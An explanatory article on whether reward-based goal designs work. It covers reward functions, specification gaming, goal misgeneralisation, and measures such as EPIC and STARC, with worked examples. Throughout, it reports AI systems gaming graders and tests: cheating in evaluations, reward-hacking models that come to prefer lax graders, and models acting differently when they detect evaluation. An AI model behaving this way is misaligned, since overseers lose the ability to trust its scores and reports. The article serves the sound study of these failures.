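# Evaluating whether a reward-based goal design works in general-purpose AI agents

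## Rewards, goals and what it means for a design to work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule assigns a number called a reward to what it did, and the training procedure changes the program so that actions with high rewards become more likely. Developers use this method to train programs that play board games, robots, and the language models that now write software and operate computers. They choose what to reward, hoping that training will produce a program that aims at what they had in mind.

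That choice and the training built around it make up a reward-based goal design. A high score is weak evidence that such a design has worked, because programs with quite different goals can earn it.

### The learning loop

The standard account comes from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The learner is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment is in a new state. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. It chooses whether to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go home to recharge, based only on whether its battery is high or low. The reward is 1 for each can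 and −3 if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers. The agent's policy is its way of choosing actions. Formally, the policy gives the probability of each available action in each state. Training changes the policy but not the reward function.

If the can-collecting robot weighed only the next reward, it would never recharge, because the trip home earns nothing and even waiting brings in the odd can. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, usually with later rewards discounted:

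$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return, and a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 instead of infinity. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

An agent must choose before it has received the whole return, so many agents learn a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state onward. A state's value can differ from the reward for leaving it. In another of the chapter's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid of 25 squares, and any move out of square A earns 10. With γ = 0.9, A has a value of only 8.8, because the move puts the agent near the edge of the grid, where it loses a point each time it bumps into the edge. Leaving square B earns 5, and B has a value of 5.3.

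An agent that compares plans before acting generally uses this learned estimate, because the reward function scores only what has already happened. If the estimate is wrong about a plan, the reward can correct it only after the agent has carried the plan out. The estimate may be badly wrong for a plan unlike anything in training.

### How much depends on the reward function

The reward function can be a tiny part of the code, yet changing it can reverse what a program learns to do. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, would get better at winning Reversi if it were trained with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the two signs were swapped and nothing else changed, the program would get better at losing. Trying to lose against an opponent with the same aim is a different game that needs its own strategy.

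Something close to this has happened by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a project that trained a language model on people's ratings of its text. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed a second term in the formula, which concerns how natural the text is, so the output stayed fluent. The raters had instructions to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write only such text. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only when it had finished.

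A flipped sign in the reward is obvious from the result, but a smaller error may not be. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, for example, warns against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it may find a way to take pieces but lose the game.

### Graders for language-model agents

For a language model, the state is roughly the text so far, and an action is whatever the model writes next, including a command to a tool. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions with search tools, allows four actions: think, use a tool, cite a source and answer. The episode ends with the answer, and the score depends on it. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a service the company is winding down, explains how training uses the scores. The model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights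 (the internal numbers that determine its output) to make high-scoring answers more likely. A grader can be a program, another model or a person.

When a program can check the outcome, the grader can be a test, such as whether the answer to a sum matches or the code runs correctly. *UI-Mate* (2026) builds such tests for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each test must return 0 in the starting state and 1 in a reference state where the task is complete. This requirement rules out plainly broken tests, but it covers only two of many possible states, so a test could meet it and still accept a half-finished job. The developers therefore add a stage that checks whether the test matches the instruction.

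Medical advice and long reports have no such test, so developers often score them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second model judges one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) calculate the score by adding the weights of the desired features that are present and the undesired features that are absent, then dividing by the total weight. Suppose a rubric gives 5 for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and −2 for inventing a reference. An answer that names the interaction, doesn't mention a doctor and invents no reference scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2), or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a plain pass/fail test is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

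The number also depends on which model does the judging, so the same rubric can produce different reward functions with different judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models on answers to 1,000 medical prompts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 83% and Qwen3-30B-A3B on 62%. Nearly all of Qwen3-30B-A3B's errors were cases where it gave credit and the majority did not.

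The reward model is an older kind of grader that learns to predict human preferences and then scores answers in place of people. In OpenAI's 2019 project, people picked the best of four samples, and the company collected 60,000 such choices for summaries. OpenAI had asked for accuracy, but labellers in a hurry favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the summarising model learned to copy. On news articles, only 2.5% of its sentences were new, compared with 96.7% in the human-written reference summaries.

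*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes a newer way to assign rewards. The developers used tests to grade tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, they dropped the conventional reward model and had the network grade its own answers against rubrics, so training improves it at both answering and grading. They trained a set of specialist models this way, then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. The rewards therefore shape the final model indirectly.

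Many designs combine graders. In the worked example in OpenAI's guide, a model answers questions about a company's security policy. Half the score is for the correct verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half is another model's mark for the explanation. A correct verdict with a worthless explanation scores 0.5, and so does a wrong verdict with a perfect explanation. The formula treats these two answers as equally good even if nobody considered whether they are, and a customer might disagree. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that being able to verify an answer does not determine what to reward or by how much.

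### Four things that can come apart

The intended objective is what the designers want achieved. The proxy reward is the reward function they use to stand in for that objective. The learned goal is what the agent pursues after training. The observed behaviour is all that a tester sees directly.

This division extends an earlier three-part one. *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) introduced a framework by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini. Analytics India Magazine summarises the part on specifications, which distinguishes an ideal specification (the "wishes"), a design specification (the "blueprint") and a revealed specification (the "behaviour"). The learned goal belongs between the blueprint and the behaviour. It is treated separately because two agents can behave alike in every situation so far and still pursue different goals.

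*Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the textbook view, which leaves little room for that gap: "The agent always learns to maximize its reward." This is a fair description of the problem a learning algorithm is meant to solve, but it is a hypothesis about any particular trained network, because training changed the network only in response to situations that came up, and several goals may fit all of them.

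Anyone who says that a design works is making three claims. The first is that the reward expresses the intention, meaning that whatever earns a high return also serves the intended objective. The second is that training gives the agent the intended goal, which a good reward does not guarantee. The third is that the agent keeps this goal outside the test. Each claim needs different evidence. A designer can examine the reward function before any agent exists, but the second claim needs evidence from the trained agent, and the third concerns situations that nobody has yet observed.

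"Works" also has a narrower sense, which causes confusion. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) note in *Specification gaming* that an agent that earns a high return through a loophole is good news for someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm worked, but a failure for someone who wanted the task done. The three claims concern the person who wanted the task done.

### A robot that collects dust

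Suppose a company builds a robot to keep an office lobby clean during the day. The intended objective is a clean floor for the people who cross it. The robot has a sensor in its bin, so the company gives the robot one point for every gram of dust the sensor registers.

**Does the reward express the intention?** Suppose the day starts with 40 grams of dust on the lobby floor, the robot needs an hour to pick it all up, and no more comes in. A robot that cleans the lobby once earns 40 points and then nothing. A robot that keeps emptying its bin onto the floor and cleaning again earns 40 points an hour, or 320 in an eight-hour day, but the floor is dirty for most of that day. If the last round ends at closing time, an inspector who arrives then will find a clean floor and a record score. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the proxy reward in a way the designers did not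 intend. The fault is in the reward function, and the company could have found it by calculating these scores by hand.

**Does training instil the intended goal?** The company fixes the reward. A ceiling camera, which we assume makes no mistakes, now measures the dust, and every minute the robot earns a score equal to the share of the floor that is clean. Tipping out the bin now loses points. In the training lobby, grit rattles against the brush, so a robot that heads for the loudest rattling cleans as well as one that tracks dust, and earns the same reward. If training happens to produce the robot that seeks rattling, and the company tries it in a lobby where a bristly doormat rattles the brush most, it will scrub the mat all day while dust settles everywhere else. The new reward function would have given that day a poor score, so the reward did not cause the failure. This is goal misgeneralisation,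 in which an agent competently pursues a wrong goal in a new situation even though the reward was right in training.

**Does the goal hold outside the test?** The company adds doormats, and whatever else it can think of, until the robot goes after dust in every lobby where anyone tries it. But all of those lobbies had a ceiling camera, which was needed to give rewards in training and to measure results in the tests. A robot that cleans only where it detects a camera would have passed every test. The customer's lobby has no camera, so the robot stays on its charger.

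This robot also seems never to have had the intended goal, so its failure is arguably of the same kind as the doormat failure. The two are still worth separating because they take different tests to detect. The company could expose the rattle-seeker by buying a doormat, but repeating its usual tests would not expose this robot, because the camera is always visible in them. That would take a hidden camera or an inspection of the robot's controls.

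### Why general-purpose agents are harder to judge

Most of these difficulties are smaller in a board game. The reward for winning is very nearly the intended objective. The rules determine which positions can arise, and a test game is the same kind of thing as a real one. A tester can't try every position, but knows the full set from which the tested positions are drawn.

CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* reports a definition of general-purpose AI as models that can perform a wide range of tasks instead of one function. An agent of this kind can face an open-ended range of situations. A user can connect it to software created after testing ended and ask for something no tester thought of. A low failure rate in testing is evidence of a low failure rate on similar tasks, but it is much weaker evidence about the kinds of task that the tests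 left out, and no one has a list of those.

A model may appear to have an ability because it finished a hard task, when it actually exploited the task or the environment around it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

The other difficulty is that the agent can model its own grader. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* allows for an agent that knows how its reward is computed, but treats the computation as external to the agent and not something it can change at will. This assumption is reasonable for a program in a sealed simulator. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it fails for an agent working in the real world, where the agent's actions can affect the computer that stores the reward function or the people whose preferences the function represents.

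An agent's knowledge of its grader matters even when the agent cannot alter the grader. A Reversi program gains nothing from modelling its grader, but a language model can reason about what a rubric or test is likely to accept, and training can make it act on that reasoning. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* describes models trained on 1,073 short dialogues in which an assistant games a stated scoring rule on a low-stakes task. After training, the models exploited new scoring rules and expressed a preference for graders likely to overlook poor answers. This is an example of reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

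A reward-seeking agent can behave exactly like one with the intended goal as long as it believes that the grader rewards the intended behaviour. It may also be able to tell when a grader is present. According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. The cleaning robot needed a visible camera to detect its grader, but a language model can infer that a grader is present from the wording of the task, and hiding every such clue is much harder than hiding a camera.

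## Checking whether a reward function expresses the intended objective

The company with the cleaning robot could have found the flaw in its first reward by adding up a day's scores by hand. Designers of larger systems need more general methods, and they also need to know whether any reward function could express what they want. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, some reward function always can, because "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time.

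### Which goals a reward function can express

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preferences must also cover gambles, such as a 30% chance of one history and a 70% chance of another. Their Markov Reward Theorem concerns rewards that depend only on the agent's latest step. Such a reward, with a discount rate that may vary from step to step, reproduces the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

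- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent. Having no opinion is not allowed.
- **Transitivity.** A designer who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Independence.** A designer who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B in A's place.
- **Continuity.** If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
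- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and they are enough to give every complete history a number. The fifth lets a designer split that number into rewards for single steps. If *u* is the value of a history, *t* a step and *h* whatever follows it, then

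$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

The theorem has a formal version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs.

Some ordinary goals break the fifth axiom. Suppose a robot passes two doors and should lock exactly one of them, but can't see the first door from the second. Whether it should lock the second door depends on whether it locked the first. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this goal, because it would have to be both higher and lower for locking the second door than for leaving it unlocked. Adding a record of the first door to the state fixes this, and Bowling and colleagues point out that the same kind of fix works for a similar counterexample. The problem should be milder for a language model, whose state usually includes the text of what it has already done.

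Goals with a minimum requirement can break independence, and a longer memory does not fix this. Suppose a delivery company wants as many deliveries as possible with an average of no more than two complaints a day. Plan A brings 10 deliveries and 2 complaints a day, and plan B brings 20 deliveries and 3 complaints, so the company prefers A. If a coin flip decides each morning whether the vans go out, plan A averages 5 deliveries and 1 complaint. Plan B averages 10 deliveries and 1.5 complaints, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers B. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that biological drives are minimum requirements of this kind, and that no single reward can represent them.

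Strict priorities violate continuity. A hospital may want a robot that never accepts any extra risk to a patient to work faster. If the reward includes a finite penalty for injuries, faster deliveries can outweigh a small enough risk. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that goals like this need a reward with at least two components, which the agent compares in order of priority.

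A designer starting from scratch would probably have the most trouble with completeness, because few people have a view on most pairs of things a general-purpose agent might do.

 

Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the reward from the designer's preferences, but its running time grows with the number of possible pairs of observation and action. The can-collecting robot has only a handful of such pairs, while a language model has about as many as there are texts it could read and write. For a language model, then, even when the theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists, the algorithm would take too long to find it.

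The result also depends on how the theorem connects goals to behaviour. The theorem counts one policy as better than another if, from some point onward, the designer always prefers the histories that the first policy produces. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) calls this a natural view but only one of several.

### Different numbers, same goal

Abel and Ho also argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, because rewards have meaning only through the preferences they produce. Two reward functions can therefore look quite different and still express the same goal.

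The simplest case is positive scaling. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies as it was. A less obvious case is potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by action *a* to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose a robot starts in a lobby and can reach its dock directly or through a corridor. The discount rate is 0.9, the task ends at the dock, and the potentials are 2 for the lobby, 10 for the corridor and 0 for the dock.

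| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby to dock | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |
| Lobby to corridor | 0 | 0 + 9 − 2 = 7 |
| Corridor to dock | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Corridor to lobby | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 10 = −8.2 |

The original reward function gives a reward for reaching the dock, while the shaped one gives none for the last move through the corridor. Yet shaping lowers the return of both routes by 2, from 5 to 3 for the direct route and from 9 to 7 for the corridor route. That difference is the potential of the lobby, because every later potential is added once and subtracted once.

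The penalty for going back makes shaping safe. Without it, a robot given a bonus of 7 for entering the corridor could earn about 36.8 by walking back and forth forever, compared with 16 for going through the corridor to the dock.

When outcomes depend on chance, the rewards for different outcomes can also change without affecting how policies rank, as long as each action's average reward stays the same. For example, if a delivery succeeds half the time whatever the robot does, a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 5 for both. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) calls this redistribution. It relies on an earlier proof that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

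Subtracting one reward function from another is a poor test of whether they agree. The difference can be large between a reward function and its double, even though both rank behaviors the same way, and it is small between a tiny reward function and its negative, which rank behaviors in opposite orders.

### EPIC

Designers want to know a policy's regret, which is how much of the intended objective it loses compared with the best policy. If a proxy sends the robot straight to the dock, the regret under the original reward is 9 − 5 = 4.

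The usual way to check a reward function is to train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can fail this test because training failed, and a bad one can pass because the test didn't expose its errors. For example, suppose a user ranks three places A, B, C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, so the error shows only when A is closed and the agent goes to C, the user's least favourite.

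Their alternative, EPIC, compares two reward functions without training anything. It begins by canonicalising each one, which means converting it to a standard form that is the same for all shaped versions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here *S* and *S′* are states and *A* is an action, all drawn at random. The formula adds the discounted average reward for leaving the new state, subtracts the average for leaving the old one, and subtracts a constant. If all three states in the lobby example are equally likely and the original reward is 0 for every move not in the table, the formula gives 1.83 for the move from lobby to dock under both the original and the shaped reward.

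EPIC then draws many transitions from a chosen "coverage distribution" and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards. The distance is

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Scaling the rewards does not change their correlation, so it does not change the distance either.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret. If π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> are the best policies for rewards *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*, and *G<sub>A</sub>* is the return under *R<sub>A</sub>*, then

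$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D(R_A,R_B)$$

The norm ‖*R<sub>A</sub>*‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards, and *K* grows when the coverage distribution gives little probability to transitions that the two policies make. The bound holds even in environments where nobody has trained an agent, provided the coverage is adequate. But it is loose. With three states, two actions, uniform coverage and γ = 0.9, the multiplier in front of the norm and the distance can be as high as 2,880. The theorem is therefore more useful for showing that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero than for certifying a particular reward.

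Their main experiment used a simulated maze with a known true reward. They learned four rewards from data, built a fifth by hand to make the method give a wrong result, and trained new agents on each. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random coverage | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
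| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The distance separated good learned rewards from bad ones in both mazes. Mirage matches the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. A randomly moving agent seldom finds that spot, so with random coverage Mirage looked better than every learned reward, although agents trained on it did about as badly as any. Mixing random and expert movement revealed the flaw. This fix requires knowing roughly where to look, which is much harder for an agent with a web browser than for a point moving through a maze.

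A small distance also doesn't guarantee successful training, because the regret theorem is about the best possible policy for each reward, and real training can produce a much worse one. The distance between the two lobby rewards is zero, but an agent may learn faster from the one that rewards it at the first step.

### STARC

Skalse and colleagues set a stricter standard for measuring the distance between two reward functions. They measure regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so losing 4 points matters more when the gap is 5 than when it is 500. They also consider any change of policy that does not lower the return under the second reward, not only a switch to the best policy under that reward.

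A distance *d* is sound if a small value is sufficient for low worst-case regret. Formally, there is a constant *U* such that whenever the second reward rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

where *J*₁ is the expected return under the first reward. A distance is complete if a small value is also necessary: there is a positive constant *L* such that some pair of policies meeting the same condition loses at least *L* times the gap times the distance. An unsound distance can pass a dangerous reward, and an incomplete one can raise the alarm over a harmless one.

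EPIC fails on both counts. A button that turns on either a green or a red light shows how it raises false alarms. One reward function gives 1 when a press turns on green and 0.1 when it turns on red, and another gives the reverse. If green comes up 80% of the time, the average reward for a press is 0.82 under the first function and 0.28 under the second. Both averages are positive whatever the odds, and nothing else earns a reward, so both functions rank policies by how much and how early they press the button. Skalse and colleagues use a pair with this structure to prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies the same way in every environment.

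The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose two rewards each add 1,000 for heads and subtract 1,000 for tails on a fair coin that the agent cannot influence. One also adds 1 for cleaning the floor, and the other subtracts 1 for it. The coin dominates the correlation, so EPIC puts the two rewards close together, although they favor opposite choices in everything the agent controls. This is consistent with EPIC's regret theorem, because the bound grows with the size of the rewards, including the part the agent cannot influence.

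STARC is a family of distances that avoids both errors. It canonicalises each reward in a way that removes redistribution as well as shaping. One method picks any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and uses its value function *V*:

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

The average covers only the states that the action can lead to, so the coin no longer affects the result. STARC then divides the result by its own size to remove scaling, and measures the distance between the two normalised rewards. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is sound and complete, and is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. They also proved that any other sound and complete distance agrees with STARC to within constant factors.

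In 49,152 comparisons of rewards in small random environments, distances from a standard version of STARC had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC did less well on a simulated robot arm with continuous movement. It estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy at about 0.90, when the correct distance is zero. It estimated the distance between the true reward and its negation at 1.71, so the order was right, but 0.90 was too far from zero to certify the copy as safe.

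STARC needs the environment's transition probabilities, or at least samples from them, to be this precise, and its guarantee covers only that environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) adds that computing a value function can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The missing reference reward

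Both methods measure how far a proxy is from a reference reward, which must already express the intended objective. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them when the true rewards are available, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rare outside benchmarks. Nobody has such a reward for an open-ended agent, and designers who had one could usually train on it directly.

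Benchmarks can have the same problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated ways of writing rewards for simulated robots. In its tests, simple scripts that made a humanoid hop backwards or rock in place scored about as well on the supplied walking and crawling rewards as the high-scoring trained policies. A proxy at distance zero from those rewards would have the same loophole.

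The reference can instead be inferred from people's behaviour, but the result can be very sensitive to wrong assumptions about how they make decisions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies methods that assume a person acts roughly optimally and infer the reward from their behaviour. It proves that an arbitrarily small mistake about how much the person discounts the future can produce a STARC distance of about 0.5 from the true reward, on a scale where 1 means the opposite ranking of policies. These are worst cases, and extra knowledge about the reward might rule some of them out.

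Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the largest cluster of similar rewards. This would catch errors peculiar to one method, but not errors in data the methods share, such as the hurried labellers' preference for copied sentences in OpenAI's summarisation project. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient instead checks the proxy against a person's rankings of sample behaviour, which replaces the reference reward with judgements about a limited set of examples.

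Even with a perfect reference, comparing reward functions would show only whether the reward expresses the intended objective. EPIC and STARC take two reward functions as input and do not evaluate the agent. A reward computed from the cleaning robot's error-free ceiling camera could be at distance zero from the intended one, and the robot that learned to chase rattling would still stay on the doormat.

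## When a proxy reward stays reliable under strong optimisation

EPIC and STARC measure the gap between a proxy reward and the intended one. In practice the gap is almost never zero, and training pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour gets the highest proxy reward, even when that reward is wrong. A designer therefore needs to know how much error a proxy can contain before optimising it does harm.

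Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, start with a very strict standard. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{intended}}(\pi) > J_{\text{intended}}(\pi')$$

where *J* is the expected return. A switch from π to π′ then looks like progress on the proxy and makes things worse. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable. Ties are harmless under this definition, so an unhackable proxy may rate two policies equally when the designer prefers one of them.

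Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, and compare two proxies that leave something out:

| Rooms the robot cleans | Intended return | Proxy counting attic and bedroom | Proxy counting attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the first row above the second, while the owner prefers the second. The other proxy rates those two rows equally. It never reverses the owner's preference, even for the five choices of rooms that the table omits.

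Whether an omission is safe depends on the exact values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives more reward for cleaning the other two rooms than for cleaning the kitchen alone, even though the kitchen is worth more than both together.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

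The safe proxy in the table is safe only if the robot does the same thing every day, and it becomes hackable if the robot can also act at random. Suppose the robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen on a random 90% of days and stays on its charger on the rest. Its average intended return is 1.8, and its average return on the attic-and-bedroom proxy is 0.9. If it switches to cleaning just the attic every day, the proxy return rises to 1 but the intended return falls to 1.

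Skalse and colleagues' first theorem generalises this. It applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an "open set", meaning some policy together with every slight variation of its action probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if either it ranks the policies exactly as the intended reward does or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

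The proof rests on the fact that return is linear in visit counts. If *F*(*s*, *a*) is the discounted number of times that a policy can expect to take action *a* in state *s*, then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Each policy is therefore a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Each reward function is an arrow, and a policy's return depends on how far its point lies in the arrow's direction. Take the arrows for two rewards, remove any part along which visit counts cannot vary, and scale both to length 1. Call the results *r*₁ and *r*₂. If the rewards rank policies differently, the arrows point in different directions and *r*₁ · *r*₂ is less than 1. Now consider a step in the direction *d* = *r*₁ − *r*₂:

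$$r_1 \cdot d = 1 - r_1 \cdot r_2 > 0, \qquad r_2 \cdot d = r_1 \cdot r_2 - 1 < 0$$

A small step along *d* raises the first return and lowers the second. Because the set is open, a small enough step stays inside it.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only policies within a margin of the best return, however small, so assuming that competent training won't produce bad policies doesn't avoid the result. It also holds for policies that are almost, but not quite, deterministic.

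The second theorem is more encouraging. It concerns finite sets of policies, where a small step from one policy to another may not be possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the corrected version: for any intended reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies and ranks them differently from the intended reward. The proof gradually rotates the intended reward vector towards its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap ranks, so the rotation can stop at the first tie.

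The original statement omitted the condition about the line. Suppose a robot can only clean every day, never clean, or toss a coin once to choose permanently between the two. The coin toss gives visit counts halfway between those of the other options. Any reward therefore ranks the three in one order, in the reverse order, or as equal, so there is no partial tie to stop at.

Even in its corrected form, the second theorem is of limited use to a designer because its construction starts from the intended reward, which the designer does not have. EPIC and STARC are limited for the same reason.

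### Proxies that track the goal under ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too strict a requirement for a real proxy. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to capture the goal for the kind of behaviour they have in mind. Their definition represents that behaviour with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward function counts as a proxy if its rewards have a positive correlation *r* with the intended rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns a lower intended return than the base policy.

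In a traffic simulator, a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The intended objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. Speed qualifies as a proxy because faster traffic goes with shorter commutes when humans drive. An agent that optimises speed learns to block the on-ramps with its own cars, so that highway traffic flows freely while everyone on the ramps waits indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so the correlation seen in human driving gives no evidence about what happens when a car does.

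This suggests keeping the agent near situations that the base policy visits. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that the intended return improves by at least

$$\frac{\Delta J_{\text{intended}}}{\sigma_{\text{intended}}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta J_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where Δ*J* is the gain over the base policy and σ is the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. The quantity χ² measures departure from the base policy's visits. To calculate it, divide the new policy's frequency of each state and action by the base policy's frequency, average this ratio over the new policy's visits, and subtract 1.

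Suppose *r* is 0.8, and the new policy drops half of what the base policy did and does the other half twice as often. Then χ² is 1 and the square-root term is 0.6, so the proxy return has to rise by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement in the true return. A rise of 0.8 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25 standard deviations. The bound does not apply if the new policy does anything the base policy never does.

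The remedy is to train on the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². Language model developers already use a similar penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's action probabilities have moved from the base model's. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer the χ² penalty for two reasons. First, small changes in action can add up over time, and a penalty on action probabilities can miss this. In a simulator of diabetes care, an agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy's actions while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Second, the χ² penalty rises much more steeply than the KL penalty for behaviour that is very rare under the base policy.

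They tested the remedy on the traffic and diabetes simulators and three other tasks. In the pandemic task, an agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits political cost. In the chatbot task, a small reward model is the proxy for a larger one. In the gridworld, a robot earns proxy reward for watering tomatoes, but also for standing in a sprinkler, where it sees every tomato as watered. The table gives median intended returns, and higher is better.

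| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Diabetes (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

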